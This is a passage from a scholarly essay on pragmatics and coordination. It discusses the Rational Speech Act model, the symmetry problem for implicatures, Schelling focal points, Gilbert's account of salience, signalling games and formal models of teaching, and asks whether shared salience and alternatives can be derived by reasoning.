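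Other results suggest the opposite. On hearing "the big ...", listeners tend to expect an object that has a smaller counterpart nearby. Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus, in *The Role Of Perspective In Identifying Domains Of Reference*, found that from the earliest moments listeners narrowed the candidates to objects whose counterpart the speaker could also see.

Heller, Parisien and Stevenson (2016), in *Perspective-taking behavior as the probabilistic weighing of multiple domains*, proposed a model that could produce both patterns. Their listener considers two sets of objects at once, the ones in the listener's own view and the ones in the speaker's. If $o$ is an object and $w$ the words, then

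$$P(o\mid w)\propto \alpha\,P(w\mid o,\text{own})\,P(o\mid \text{own})+(1-\alpha)\,P(w\mid o,\text{speaker's})\,P(o\mid \text{speaker's})$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the listener's own view. A purely egocentric listener has an $\alpha$ of 1, and a listener who considers only what the speaker can see has an $\alpha$ of 0. In a simplified candle case, where each view picks out exactly one candle, $\alpha$ is just the probability that the listener gives to the hidden one. Roughly equal weights fitted the earlier results better than either extreme.

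Ryskin, Stevenson and Heller (2020), in *Probabilistic weighting of perspectives in dyadic communication*, applied the model to 152 people who worked in pairs and took turns to speak and listen. When a speaker could see two bananas of different sizes but the listener could see only one, speakers mentioned size 66% of the time. They did so 98% of the time when both people could see both objects, and 8% of the time when there was only one. Treating the 66% as a mixture of the other two habits gives a weight on the speaker's own view of

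$$\alpha=\frac{0.66-0.08}{0.98-0.08}\approx 0.64$$

For listeners, a weight of 0.27 fitted the eye movements best, and it fell from 0.43 in the first half of the session to 0.20 in the second. The estimates for speakers and listeners come from different kinds of data, so the gap between them is tentative. Still, listeners seem to use the speaker's point of view early, as one source of evidence among others. The model requires an estimate of what the other person can see, but no third level for what each thinks the other thinks.

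### Sharing a background and knowing that one shares it

*Unconfounding Common Ground* (Keysar, 1997) argues that many experiments do not distinguish a listener's use of common ground from their use of private knowledge. A listener who knows the same things as the speaker will often find the right referent by relying on private knowledge alone. A proper test has to keep the information the same and change only whether it is common ground.

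The same distinction applies to premise 4. Rubio-Fernández and Jara-Ettinger imagine a stranger on a plane who looks up from the news and remarks that Trump has done it again. Most hearers will think of Donald Trump because nobody else comes to mind. They share the relevant background with the speaker but don't need to know that they do. But a hearer whose best friend at college was called "Trump" has two candidates, and needs to realise that the stranger has never heard of the friend. Knowing what is shared matters when the hearer's own background suggests a competing reading, as it did for Bob with the two films.

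Such knowledge can also make up for a lack of shared background. Participants who remembered that the director couldn't see the smallest candle picked the right one, although their own view of the grid suggested another. In *The Multiple Perspectives Theory of Mental States in Communication*, Heller and Brown-Schmidt (2023) argue that communication depends on differences in knowledge as much as on mutual knowledge, and that people therefore keep separate representations of themselves and their partner and compare them as they talk. Sincere questions, for example, would have little point if the other person never knew anything the asker didn't.

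So premise 4 is too strict if it requires common ground in any of the technical senses, and slightly too strict even if it requires only a match. A hearer needs either a background that matches the speaker's on the point at issue or a roughly correct idea of how the speaker's differs. A learner who sorts objects by colour and shape, as the teacher of "tam" does, has a matching background and can learn the word without thinking about the teacher's habits. A learner who notices only weight would need some idea of how the teacher's background differs, and might not gain it however long they sat with the teacher and the blue ball.

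## Where the relevant alternatives come from

Sharing a speaker's background includes agreeing with her about what else she could have said. In Goodman and Frank's example of the three faces, the listener doubts that the friend wears a hat only because the speaker could have said "my friend has a hat" and didn't. A verbal account can leave these alternatives vague, but the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which Goodman and Frank use for this reasoning, cannot run until someone lists them. The model is therefore a good test of premise 3, that the learner needs such a list, and of premise 5, that the inference does not produce one.

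### The model and what goes into it

Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, builds the model in three layers. The lowest is a literal listener, who hears an utterance $u$, discards every state of the world $m$ in which $u$ is false, and otherwise goes by the prior $P(m)$. If $T(u,m)$ is 1 when $u$ is true in $m$ and 0 when it is false, then

$$L_0(m\mid u)\propto T(u,m)\,P(m)$$

The speaker knows the state. She favours utterances that would lead the literal listener to it and that take little effort:

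$$S_1(u\mid m)\propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\ln L_0(m\mid u)-c(u)]\big)$$

Here $c(u)$ is the cost of the utterance, and $\alpha$ controls how consistently she picks the best one. At $\alpha=0$ she speaks at random, and at very high values she always picks the best. With $\alpha=1$ and no costs, she uses each utterance in proportion to the probability that the literal listener, on hearing it, would give to the true state. Finally, a pragmatic listener reasons backwards from what she said:

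$$L_1(m\mid u)\propto S_1(u\mid m)\,P(m)$$

These three lines capture much of Grice's theory, since the speaker is truthful, informative and brief. The literal listener is only a starting point for the reasoning, and no such people need exist.

The modeller has to supply the possible states, the available utterances and their literal meanings, the prior, the costs and $\alpha$ before the model can run. Degen says the literal meanings are "standardly taken to be mutually known". Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2015), in *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference*, assume common knowledge with as many levels as the inference needs, and say they posit the alternatives "case-by-case".

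Other assumptions are less visible. Degen, Scontras and Tessler point out in *Summary and outlook* that giving speaker and listener the same prior puts their knowledge of the world into the common ground. The choice of states also fixes the question under discussion, the question that the utterance is supposed to address. If the states record only how many cookies Alex ate, no utterance can be about whether Alex enjoyed them. Degen and colleagues call the problem of deciding which features of a situation belong in the model "unsolved – and indeed unsolvable".

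### Adding one more sentence

Suppose somebody says, "Alex ate some of the cookies." Suppose also that there are three possible states (Alex ate none, some but not all, or all of them), each with a prior of 1/3, and three possible utterances, "none", "some" and "all", with equal costs. Let $\alpha$ be 1. "Some" is literally true even if Alex ate every cookie, so a literal listener who hears it assigns a probability of 0.5 to Alex having eaten all of them and 0.5 to Alex having eaten some but not all.

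A speaker who knows that Alex ate them all has two true things to say. "All" would make the literal listener certain and "some" would only get him halfway, so she says "some" one time in three. If Alex left a few, "some" is the only true thing she can say. The pragmatic listener therefore arrives at

$$L_1(\text{all}\mid\text{“some”})=\frac{1/3}{1/3+1}=0.25$$

The fall from 0.5 to 0.25 is the model's version of the implicature "not all".

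Now let the speaker also say "some but not all", at no extra cost. If Alex left a few, she has a choice here too, and by the same arithmetic she says "some" only one time in three:

$$L_1(\text{all}\mid\text{“some”})=\frac{1/3}{1/3+1/3}=0.5$$

The implicature is gone. The listener can still reason that the speaker would have said "all" if she had meant all, but he can equally reason that she would have said "some but not all" if she had meant that. The meanings of the old words and the way the two of them reason have not changed.

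The division into states also matters. Degen's example has four cookies and so five states, each with a prior of 0.2. After "some", the literal listener assigns a probability of 0.25 to Alex having eaten all four, and the pragmatic listener assigns 0.0625, much lower than in the three-state version. The difference comes from the uniform prior, which gives "all" a probability of one third on the coarse division and one fifth on the fine one. Merging the three middle states makes no difference in itself, as Degen notes. Even a uniform prior therefore carries an assumption, because it depends on how the modeller divides the possibilities. The model also implies that "some" should suggest "not all" more strongly with ten cookies than with three. As far as Degen knew in 2023, nobody had tested this in detail.

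Adding "some but not all" to the list in the five-state version weakens the implicature but does not remove it. The probability of "all" is then 0.13, because the prior already favoured "not all" by three to one. But if Alex usually clears the plate, a literal listener who hears "some" might still give "all" a probability of 0.75. With the longer utterance on the list, the pragmatic listener raises that to 0.87, whereas the implicature should lower it.

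### The symmetry problem

To solve what linguists call the symmetry problem, a theory has to explain why hearers who are told that some players responded infer that the unspoken alternative "all of them responded" is false, and never that "not all of them responded" is false. Schwarz and Wagner's *Symmetry resolution and blocking* (2024) shows this asymmetry with a simple test. Another person can object, "No, all of them did!", but it would be bizarre to object, "No, not all of them did!", because nobody takes the speaker to have implied that they all did.

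The oldest answer is that the alternatives come from scales of words. Since the linguist Laurence Horn's work of 1972, many theories have assumed that English speakers know ordered lists such as "some", "most", "all", and that a hearer considers only the words further up the list than the one the speaker used. Bergen and colleagues point out that the only formal requirement on a scale is that higher items be logically stronger, and that "some" and "some but not all" meet it too. Theorists therefore have to stipulate which scales English has, though what they stipulate could still correctly describe what speakers know.

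In 2007, Roni Katzir replaced the lists with a rule that an alternative may be no more complex than the sentence the speaker used. As the linguist Brian Buccola summarises it, a hearer may delete part of the sentence, replace part of it with a single word, or replace part of it with a phrase the conversation has already supplied. Only the last of these depends on context. Replacing "some" with "all" follows the rule, whereas "some but not all" needs extra structure. Unlike scales, the rule derives the alternatives, and a hearer who knows the language can apply it without knowing anything about the particular speaker.

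Fox and Katzir (2011), in *On the characterization of alternatives*, add that context can never rule out just one of two symmetric alternatives. If the grammar allows both, the hearer should draw neither implicature. This would count against the presupposition argument, since what was salient to anyone would make no difference in these cases.

In Schwarz and Wagner's counterexample, somebody asks two children how they protect their teeth. The first says, "I brush my teeth. I don't eat candy." The second says, "I brush my teeth too", and seems to admit to eating candy. If the first child had said "I don't floss" instead of "I don't eat candy", the same reply would suggest that the second child doesn't floss either. The sentences have the same form in both versions. Hearers choose the right alternative because they know that candy is bad for teeth and floss is good for them. Someone who thought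 floss was harmful would presumably draw the opposite conclusion.

Bergen and colleagues include both alternatives and give the longer one a higher cost. In the three-state example, a cost of about 1.4 on "some but not all" brings the probability of "all" after "some" down from 0.5 to 0.33, and higher costs bring it close to the original 0.25. They describe a costly utterance as becoming less salient to both parties. If so, effort produces some of the salience, which is the kind of derivation that premise 5 rules out. But the costs are still an input, and they determine the direction of the inference. Moving the same cost from "some but not all" to "all" raises the probability to 0.67. Bergen and colleagues are largely agnostic about what determines cost, and assume only that utterances with more words cost more.

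### Where complexity and cost run out

*The Symmetry Problem* (Breheny, Klinedinst and colleagues, 2018) collects cases that these answers get wrong. "Going to confession is permitted" suggests that going is optional, never that it is required. But "optional" and "required" are both single words, so Katzir's rule admits both. If they also have the same utterance cost, the RSA listener is back at 0.5. "The heater sometimes squeaks" raises the same difficulty with "always" and "intermittently".

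Negation is also a problem. "John didn't do all of the homework" suggests that he did some of it, and a hearer can infer this by denying the alternative "John didn't do any of the homework". But the opposite alternative, "John did some of the homework", is no more complex, and denying it would mean that he did none. In another of their cases, a speaker says that Bill went for a run, adds in a separate sentence that he didn't smoke, and then says that John went for a run. Hearers infer that John smoked. They deny the alternative "went for a run and didn't smoke", which no single sentence contained, so a recipe for editing sentences will not produce it.

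An explanation based on utterance length works better for "The glass is not full", which suggests that the glass isn't empty either, because "not empty" is longer than "empty". But by the same reasoning, "not safe" should suggest "not dangerous", and it doesn't. Breheny and colleagues conclude that no existing theory handles all the cases.

A defender of RSA could answer that "always" simply comes to mind more easily than "intermittently". Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, describe a speaker who works in this way:

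$$S_1(u\mid m)\propto T(u,m)\times\text{informativity}(u)^{\alpha}\times\text{salience}(u)$$

Modellers might estimate the last factor from how common each word is, much as they sometimes measure how salient people find the objects in a scene. This could well give the right result for the heater, but it adds salience to the things the modeller must supply.

Grammar can also supply too many alternatives. Feinmann (2025), in *On breaking symmetry by complexity*, observes that "Julia bought a computer" does not suggest that she didn't buy a laptop, although "laptop" is no more complex than "computer". Similarly, "Julia killed Jane" does not suggest that it wasn't murder. Making the narrower word relevant doesn't help, since "No, she bought a computer" is an odd answer to "Did Julia buy a laptop?" An RSA model with the utterances "computer" and "laptop" at equal cost has the same structure as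 the first cookie example, so it would predict an implicature that hearers don't draw. The modeller can avoid this by leaving "laptop" out, but nothing in the model justifies the omission.

Linguists are still proposing new criteria. *Revisiting the role of structural complexity in symmetry breaking* (2025) suggests that similarity to the original sentence, rather than simplicity as such, decides between the competing alternatives. Schwarz and Wagner (2026), in *Resolving symmetry without constraining alternatives*, restrict the resulting meanings instead of the alternatives. On their view, "some" cannot acquire the meaning "all" because an equally simple sentence already expresses it, and context settles what this condition leaves open. The condition, as they stated it in 2024, seems to have its own trouble with confession, since "optional" is an equally simple way to say "permitted but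 not required". It matters more for the presupposition argument that they return part of the choice to context.

### Children who know "all" but don't use it

The linguistic examples are mostly judgements about what adults would infer. In *Accessing the unsaid*, Barner, Brooks and Bale (2011) tested preschoolers, who might not have the list of alternatives. Preschoolers often accept "some" where adults expect "all", and Barner and colleagues suspected that they can compare the two words but don't think of "all" as an alternative to "some".

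In one experiment, four-year-olds saw pictures in which, for example, three animals were all sleeping. The children tended to accept that some of the animals were sleeping, and even that *only* some of them were, which is false. Yet they almost always rejected "Only the cat and the dog are sleeping". Both sentences with "only" require a listener to rule out something the speaker left unmentioned. The second names individual animals and the picture shows a third, so the child doesn't have to come up with the alternative unaided.

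Katsos and Bishop (2011), in *Pragmatic tolerance*, offer a different explanation of why children accept weak statements. Children may notice that "some" is too weak but not think this bad enough to call the speaker wrong. When they could choose rewards of different sizes, they gave a speaker a medium one for saying "some" where "all" was true and the largest for saying "all". This tolerance probably explains part of children's usual failure to reject weak statements. It is a less convincing explanation for "only some", which children had reason to reject as false, not just unhelpful.

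Other experimenters have supplied the missing word directly. Katsos (2017), an overview of studies of children, reports that children draw implicatures more often when "all" is present, especially when it seems relevant to the question. So besides hearing the word, the child also has to see why the speaker might have used it.

These results support premise 3. Four-year-olds know the word "all", and the cat and dog sentences suggest that they can rule out an unmentioned alternative. But they do not seem to know that "all" competes with "some", and the comparison does not supply that knowledge. The results also show an easy way to get a list of alternatives. When a picture plainly shows three animals, anyone who looks at it and sorts it into animals has the same alternatives as the speaker.

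### Grammar, effort and the walk round the lawn

The best reply to premise 3 is that a language does the same for its speakers as the picture did for the children. Two strangers who speak English know the same words and the same ways of combining them, and both find long sentences more trouble than short ones, so their lists and rankings will roughly match, as premise 4 requires. Bergen and colleagues think that every grammatical sentence might count as an alternative, with cost reducing the influence of the long ones, although they call their evidence only suggestive. Scontras and colleagues hope that modellers can replace today's "largely ad hoc" choices with alternatives generated by a grammar built into the RSA model.

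This reply answers much of the worry for adults who share a language. The laptop and toothbrush examples show that grammar and effort don't settle everything, but hearers can often infer the rest from ordinary knowledge. The reply helps much less with someone who is still learning what the words mean. A learner who hears "tam" for the first time can't work out which other words the teacher chose not to use, because the learner doesn't know those words either.

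Gestures and demonstrations have no grammar in this sense, so Katzir's recipe, which needs a sentence with parts and a vocabulary of replacements, cannot be applied to them. The demonstrator at the lawn could have crossed the grass, gone round the other way, walked faster or taken off their shoes, and no fixed vocabulary determines which of these count as alternatives to the walk they took. Designers of machines that learn goals from behaviour also have to choose which alternatives count.

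Effort carries over better, because an onlooker can see that the demonstrator took a longer route and probably had a reason for it. Bergen and colleagues also describe an experiment with three signals that had no prior meaning and differed in cost, and three possible messages that differed in likelihood. Without any chance to practise together, people used the expensive signal for the least likely message and the cheap one for the most likely, which is the most efficient arrangement.

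The basic RSA model cannot reproduce this. Its literal listener interprets every meaningless signal the same way, using only the prior, so the speaker has no reason to connect any signal with any message and prefers whichever signal takes less effort. The pragmatic listener therefore learns nothing from her choice, and Bergen and colleagues prove that further rounds of reasoning never help. They get the efficient arrangement only by letting both parties consider various meanings that the signals might have. Even the people in the experiment started with a short list of signals and messages, which an onlooker at the lawn does not have.

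People may share a set of alternatives that doesn't come from language. Buccola, Križ and Chemla suggest that people favour some alternatives because they prefer certain thoughts to others, and that these preferences may have helped to shape vocabularies. "All" would then be a simple word because it expresses a concept that people find simple. If this is right, an onlooker and a demonstrator could agree about the alternatives to a walk without having a word for any of them, as long as both find the same concepts simple. Buccola and colleagues propose measuring these preferences without using language.

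## Whether reasoning can produce salience or only use it

If people prefer some thoughts to others, as Buccola and colleagues suggest, some options will stand out for most of them before they start reasoning about each other. An option is salient for a person if it stands out for them. A salient option need not be relevant (bearing on what the person wants to know or do) or informative (ruling out many possibilities). On a bus timetable, a bright red advertisement is salient. The time of the next bus is relevant, though it may look like every other number on the sheet. The serial number in the corner is very informative because it distinguishes this sheet from thousands of others, but few passengers would notice it or have any use for it.

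Premise 5 of the presupposition argument is that pragmatic inference uses a ranking of what stands out but does not produce one. Economists and philosophers have examined a closely related premise, using problems in which people must rely almost entirely on salience.

### Choosing the same thing without talking

The economist Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes games in which people win only if they make the same choice, and cannot communicate. He tried them on an informal sample:

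- **Heads or tails:** 36 people said heads and 6 said tails.
- **One number from a list of six:** 37 of 41 circled 7, 100 or 13.
- **Any positive number:** two-fifths wrote 1.
- **One square in a grid of sixteen:** 24 of 41 ticked the upper left corner.
- **A place and time to meet in New York:** a majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon.

Two people drawn from that sample would both tick the upper left corner about a third of the time. If everyone ticked squares at random, two people would match one time in sixteen.

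Schelling used the term "focal points" for choices on which people's expectations converge. Reasoning helps people find them. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads went to four different ones. Anybody can work out that a unique landmark makes a better meeting place. But Schelling thought logic usually helps only after "imagination has selected some clue to work on".

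*Thomas Schelling* (Steelman, 2005) is an interview in which Schelling describes where the question came from. He and two college friends had lost each other in San Antonio while driving across the country. Afterwards, each thought separately about where they should go if it happened again. They wanted a place that every city has exactly one of, that any police officer could point out and that they could reach by public transport. This left the town hall, the main police station and the main post office. All three chose the post office, because each had given his mother a list of cities where he would collect his mail. Reasoning narrowed the options to three buildings, and the friends chose the same one because of an experience they shared.

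The choice of Grand Central also depended on shared experience. Many of Schelling's respondents in the 1950s were students in New England. Most colleges there admitted only men or only women, and couples often met in New York under the station clock. Schelling told Steelman that students now almost never give that answer.

Details that make no difference to the payoffs can also change the focal point. When two people had to divide $100 without talking, 36 of 40 claimed $50. In another game, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to agree on how to divide a $25 tax, also without talking. Of 16 players, 12 split it in proportion to income, $10 and $15. Schelling points out that the two problems are logically the same except for the amount at stake. A player who reasoned only about the payoffs would have no reason to treat them differently.

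*The Nature of Salience* (Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, 1994) reports a more careful comparison, in which one group simply picked answers and another tried to match an unknown partner. Asked to name any day of the year, about 6% of the pickers wrote 25 December, compared with 44% of the matchers. At those rates, two matchers would both write that date about one time in five, and two pickers about one time in 300. Asked to name a flower, 35% of the pickers and 67% of the matchers chose "rose". *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* reports that later experiments have widely replicated how easily people find focal points in such games.

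Most of these differences look as if people had guessed what others would pick and then chosen it too. Colours were an exception, because the pickers' favourite was blue but people trying to match mostly chose red. Geurts (2015) distinguishes what is salient for one person from what two people can settle on as salient for both, and notes that the second need not have caught either person's attention first. So reasoning can change which option people treat as salient, but the matchers still needed some shared idea of why red was a better candidate than blue.

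### Why standing out is not yet a reason

In *Convention*, David Lewis used Schelling's results to explain how conventions could begin without an agreement. He describes a salient combination of choices as one that is unique in some conspicuous respect. It could even be uniquely bad, as long as people notice its uniqueness, expect each other to notice it, and so on. If different combinations are unique in different ways, people also have to be alike in how much importance they attach to each kind of uniqueness.

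Lewis then asks why anyone would choose the salient option. People might tend to pick it as a last resort, when they have no stronger reason to choose anything else. They might also expect this tendency in each other, or expect each other to expect it. Either expectation would give them a good reason to choose the salient option, so they would no longer be choosing it as a last resort. The tendency need not exist, as long as everybody believes that the others have it.

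Gilbert (1989), in *Rationality and Salience*, argues that without such a tendency, or a belief in one, salience gives a rational person no reason to choose the salient option. In her example, a kidnapper locks two strangers, Sally and Joe, in separate cells, each with a red, a blue, a yellow and a purple button. If they press the same colour they go free, and otherwise they die. Before they choose, both hear a radio report about the president's birthday party, where the tablecloths, clothes and food were all red. Red now stands out to both of them, and this is common knowledge between them.

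Sally should press red if Joe will, so she tries to work out what he will do. She knows that red stands out for him too, but he should press red only if she will. To work out whether she will, he has to reproduce the reasoning she has not yet finished. Adding another level of reasoning about each other's reasoning only raises the same question again.

If Sally thinks Joe is equally likely to press any of the four buttons, each gives her a 25% chance of going free. If Joe reasons in the same way, he has no reason to prefer a colour either, and further levels of reasoning change nothing. But suppose she thinks there is a 28% chance that he will press red and a 24% chance for each of the others. Red is then her best choice, and if Joe can see this, he should press red too. In this case, one step of reasoning is enough to turn a slight tendency into a firm choice.

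Sally could assume that Joe is more likely to press red. Gilbert replies that, unless her reasoning is circular, she could just as well assume this about another colour. Standing out also doesn't always count in an option's favour. If the radio had reported that Sally and Joe were both phobic about red and would do anything to avoid it, red would stand out because neither of them was going to choose it.

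Gilbert deliberately leaves out the knowledge that people usually choose the salient option. Real people have plenty of evidence for this, so her argument gives them no reason to ignore salience. It does show that shared salience is not enough even when both parties know exactly what stands out, because they also need to expect each other to act on it. In that respect her argument makes the learner's difficulty worse than premise 5 does, since the presupposition argument is mostly about learners who lack the shared salience.

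### A shared pull, a team or practice

Gilbert herself suggests that people feel an unreasoned pull towards whatever obviously stands out for everyone. Evolution could have favoured this pull, because it is useful if others feel it too. Once people know that they share it, they have good reason to follow it. She also suspects that people mistake the pull for a reason, which would explain why so many writers have thought that rationality alone recommends the salient option. Her account solves the coordination problem but leaves premise 5 in place, because people use reasoning only to approve a choice they already feel pulled towards.

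David Gauthier tried to explain coordination without relying on the pull of salience. He proposed that people in Sally's position should reduce their options to two: choosing the salient option or picking at random. With four colours, both survive for certain if both choose red, and have a one in four chance if either picks at random. Choosing red is therefore never worse than picking at random, and sometimes better. But Sally has reason to think of her options in this way only if Joe will do the same, and Gilbert argues that this raises the original question again. If both reduced their options to "blue" and "random" instead, the same payoffs would favour blue.

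Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed a different reply, team reasoning. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" and then does their part, whereas Sally asked "What should I do, given what Joe will do?" Sally and Joe do better if they both choose whatever stands out than if they both choose at random, so a team reasoner can adopt the first policy without first predicting the other person's choice. This escapes Gilbert's regress, although each still has to think that the other is reasoning as a member of the same team.

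But team reasoning needs descriptions of the options, and Bacharach allowed for people who do not notice the same features. Suppose two people have to choose the same wooden block from a pile. Two blocks are red and the rest are yellow, and one yellow block has an unusual grain. If both people notice only colour, the best policy is to take a red block, which gives them an even chance of matching. Someone who also notices the grain does better by taking that block only if the other person is more likely than not to have noticed it too. Team reasoning can determine the best use of the features people notice, but it can't make either of them notice the grain.

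Practice may be able to produce salience without any reasoning about minds. In a signalling game, a sender sees which of several situations has come up and sends a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses an action. Both win if the action suits the situation. At first the signals mean nothing and both players choose at random, but each becomes more likely to repeat whatever succeeded, and over many rounds the signals can acquire meanings. Skyrms, in *Signals*, reports that in evolutionary versions of the game with two equally likely situations, two signals and two actions, populations reach a perfect signalling system. Every other equilibrium is unstable, including those in which senders ignore the situation and receivers ignore the signal. With three or more situations, a population can get stuck using one signal for two of them. The result also doesn't hold when one of two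 situations is much more common than the other. If one situation comes up 90% of the time, a receiver who always assumes it is right 90% of the time, and so has less to gain from attending to the signals.

These models begin without any salience, and LaCroix's *On Salience and Signalling in Sender-Receiver Games* (2019) shows how some could develop within them. In his model, players learn by simple reinforcement, and salience that arises by accident gets stronger as they play. More salience helps them settle on conventions faster and avoid the bad equilibria. Herrmann and VanDrunen's *Sifting the Signal from the Noise* objects that the standard models in some sense already specify what the signals are. Their own agents have to learn which feature of their surroundings is the signal, and they succeed when the other features are uncorrelated with the signal.

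So salience does not have to be there from the start, and a learner who lacks shared salience might acquire it through trial and error. This is probably the best reply to the conclusion of the presupposition argument. It is not a counterexample to premise 5, because the agents get their salience from rewards, without inferring what anybody meant. They also need many rounds, a way to tell whether each one succeeded, and a set of features to choose among. A learner who hears "tam" once has no record of successes to learn from.

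Even a long record has to carry over to new situations. In Lewis's example, a telephone call gets cut off. Yesterday you called me, and you called back when the line went dead. Today I called you, and the line has gone dead again. Following precedent could mean you should call back, since you did so yesterday, or that I should, since the original caller did. Lewis says there are always "innumerable alternative analogies" and that precedent would be worthless if people did not happen to notice mostly the same ones.

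### Salience as a measured prior

Recursive models of communication avoid Gilbert's regress in much the same way as people with a shared pull do. The models start from an agent who does not reason about others, which in the RSA model is the literal listener. If that listener treats every signal alike, further rounds of reasoning do not help, just as they did not help Sally when she began with an even split.

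In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), Michael Frank and Noah Goodman measured one of the model's inputs directly. Participants saw three simple objects that differed in features such as colour and shape. Some acted as listeners and bet on which object a speaker meant by a word such as "blue". Others bet on which object a speaker meant by a word they did not know. Since the word told this second group nothing, their bets showed how likely each object was to be the topic, regardless of the word's meaning. Frank and Goodman used those bets as the model's prior. When they combined this prior with the model's predictions about speakers, the results had a correlation of 0.99 with the listeners' bets.

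An example with invented salience shows how much the prior can do. Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker says "blue". For the circle she could have said "circle", which applies to nothing else. If the speaker takes no account of salience and uses words in proportion to how well they pick out the object, she says "blue" half the time for the blue square and a third of the time for the blue circle. With equal priors, a pragmatic listener therefore gives the blue square a probability of 0.6. Now suppose people find the circle twice as salient as the blue square:

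$$\frac{P(\text{blue square}\mid\text{“blue”})}{P(\text{blue circle}\mid\text{“blue”})}=\frac{1/2}{1/3}\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{3}{4}$$

The probability of the blue square falls to 0.43, so the circle is now the better guess. A literal listener with the same prior would also choose the circle, giving the blue square a probability of 0.33. Pragmatic reasoning makes the blue square more probable, but not enough to change which object the listener would choose.

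Ciyang Qing and Michael Franke (2015), in *Variations on a Bayesian Theme*, compared different versions of the model. Including measured salience improved the account of listeners, but speakers seemed to choose their words without considering what stood out to the listener. If so, listeners use a salience ranking that speakers ignore, though communication can still succeed when the ranking happens to favour the right object or the words are clear enough to outweigh it.

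Les Sikos and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, compared the RSA model with a literal listener model that used only word meanings and the prior. In three experiments, RSA fitted the responses well, but no better than the literal listener model. Speakers did choose informative words, yet most listeners hardly seemed to take this into account. In most conditions where pragmatic reasoning could have helped, RSA itself predicted that listeners would behave as if they were not using it.

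These were brief web games, so people may well reason more about a partner in ordinary conversation. But the results make Frank and Goodman's correlation much weaker evidence that listeners in such games were working out the speaker's intentions. Neither study explains where the prior came from. The experimenters learned what stood out to one group of people by asking a similar group.

### Two attempts to derive relevance

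Relevance theory tries to explain the ranking instead of measuring it, by weighing the worthwhile conclusions a person can draw from information against the effort of processing it. In one of Wilson and Sperber's examples, a woman who dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken calls her dinner host to ask about the menu. The host could truthfully tell her that there will be meat, or that there will be chicken. "Chicken" is more relevant because she can draw all the conclusions she would draw from "meat" and also learns that the meal would make her ill. The host could instead say that either there will be chicken or $7^2-3$ is not 46. Since $7^2-3$ is 46, this leads to the same conclusions as "chicken", but she has to do a sum to reach them.

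This is a real derivation, because it explains relevance in terms of beliefs, goals and effort. But it gives two people the same answer only if those inputs are similar enough. A vegetarian with no allergies might draw the same practical conclusion from "meat" as from "chicken", and so find neither more relevant than the other. The effort an interpretation takes also varies between people. An onlooker who has lived among ornamental lawns will easily think of a rule against walking on the grass, whereas a visitor who has seen grass only in pastures may think of wet shoes first. Both could follow Wilson and Sperber's procedure correctly and stop at different interpretations of the walk.

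Hearers can allow for such differences. The host may know about the allergy, and the onlooker may know that the demonstrator is a gardener. Relevance theory describes how to use that knowledge. It also predicts that people with similar senses, memories and interests will often converge without it, which seems right. But it does not supply a ranking that any rational mind would arrive at, whatever its habits of attention.

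The linguist Craige Roberts, in *Information Structure in Discourse*, defines relevance in a way that depends much less on psychology. She treats a conversation as an attempt to answer questions, some of them unspoken. An assertion is relevant if, together with the common ground, it gives at least a partial answer to the question under discussion. A further question is relevant if answering it is part of a strategy for answering that one. If people are asking who came to last night's party in London, "Ann has been in Paris all week" is relevant because it rules Ann out, though it would not do so for someone who thought the party was in Paris.

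Two people with the same question and the same common ground will therefore agree about what is relevant, even if they habitually attend to different things, as long as both can follow the logic. That is a stronger guarantee than relevance theory gives. But it applies only once the question is fixed, and speakers often leave the question unspoken. English speakers can use stress to show which question they are answering. "ANN ate the cake" answers "Who ate the cake?", while "Ann ate the CAKE" answers "What did Ann eat?"

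A single new word gives a learner much less help. When the teacher holds up the blue ball and says "tam", the word would be a complete answer to either "What is this colour called?" or "What is this thing called?" A learner who thinks she is naming the colour and one who thinks she is naming the thing will both find her perfectly relevant, but they will learn different meanings for the word.

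## Shared hypothesis spaces in models of teaching

In formal models of teaching, the modeller gives teacher and learner the same list of things a lesson could mean before the lesson begins, so the learner only has to find out which one the teacher has in mind. The modeller can then calculate how much a learner gains by assuming that the teacher is trying to help, and what happens if their lists differ.

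### Two equations that need each other

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe teacher and learner with one equation each:

$$P_T(d\mid h)\propto P_L(h\mid d)^{\alpha}$$

$$P_L(h\mid d)\propto P_T(d\mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here $P_T$ is the teacher's probability of showing data $d$ (one or more examples) to convey hypothesis $h$, $P_L$ is the learner's probability for $h$ after seeing $d$, and $P(h)$ is the prior. As in the RSA model, a higher $\alpha$ means the teacher picks the best examples more consistently. Shafto and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, so their teacher sometimes shows second-best examples. Always showing the best examples would suit a teacher who knew the learner perfectly, but it is less reliable if her model of the learner is slightly wrong.

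Each equation uses the result of the other. The RSA model avoids this circularity by starting from a literal listener and stopping after a step or two. *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) instead repeats the steps until the results stop changing, at a fixed point. The calculation needs a starting table that shows how well each possible example fits each hypothesis. If all the hypotheses start out equally likely, and all the examples do too, it rescales each row of the table to add up to 1, then each column, and repeats until the numbers settle. Shafto and colleagues stress that people could reach the same answer without going through these rounds in their heads.

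The equations generally have several solutions, and the starting table determines which one the agents reach. Yang and colleagues call it a "common convention". In one of their examples, with two hypotheses and two pieces of data, the teacher always uses the first piece of data for the first hypothesis and the second for the second. A learner who doesn't share this convention and interprets the data the other way round is always wrong, but just as certain as a learner who shares it and is always right.

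Before the model can run, the teacher and learner have to share the hypotheses, the possible examples, the table that links them, and the priors.

### Teaching a rectangle with two points

Shafto and colleagues tested their model on 73 students with a "rectangle game". A teacher sees a rectangle and marks two points to help a learner work out where it is. Points inside the rectangle appear as green circles, and points outside as red crosses. When both points are inside, the model predicts that the teacher will mark opposite corners. If the learner expects corners, the best guess is the smallest rectangle that contains both points, and if the teacher expects that guess, corners are the best points to mark.

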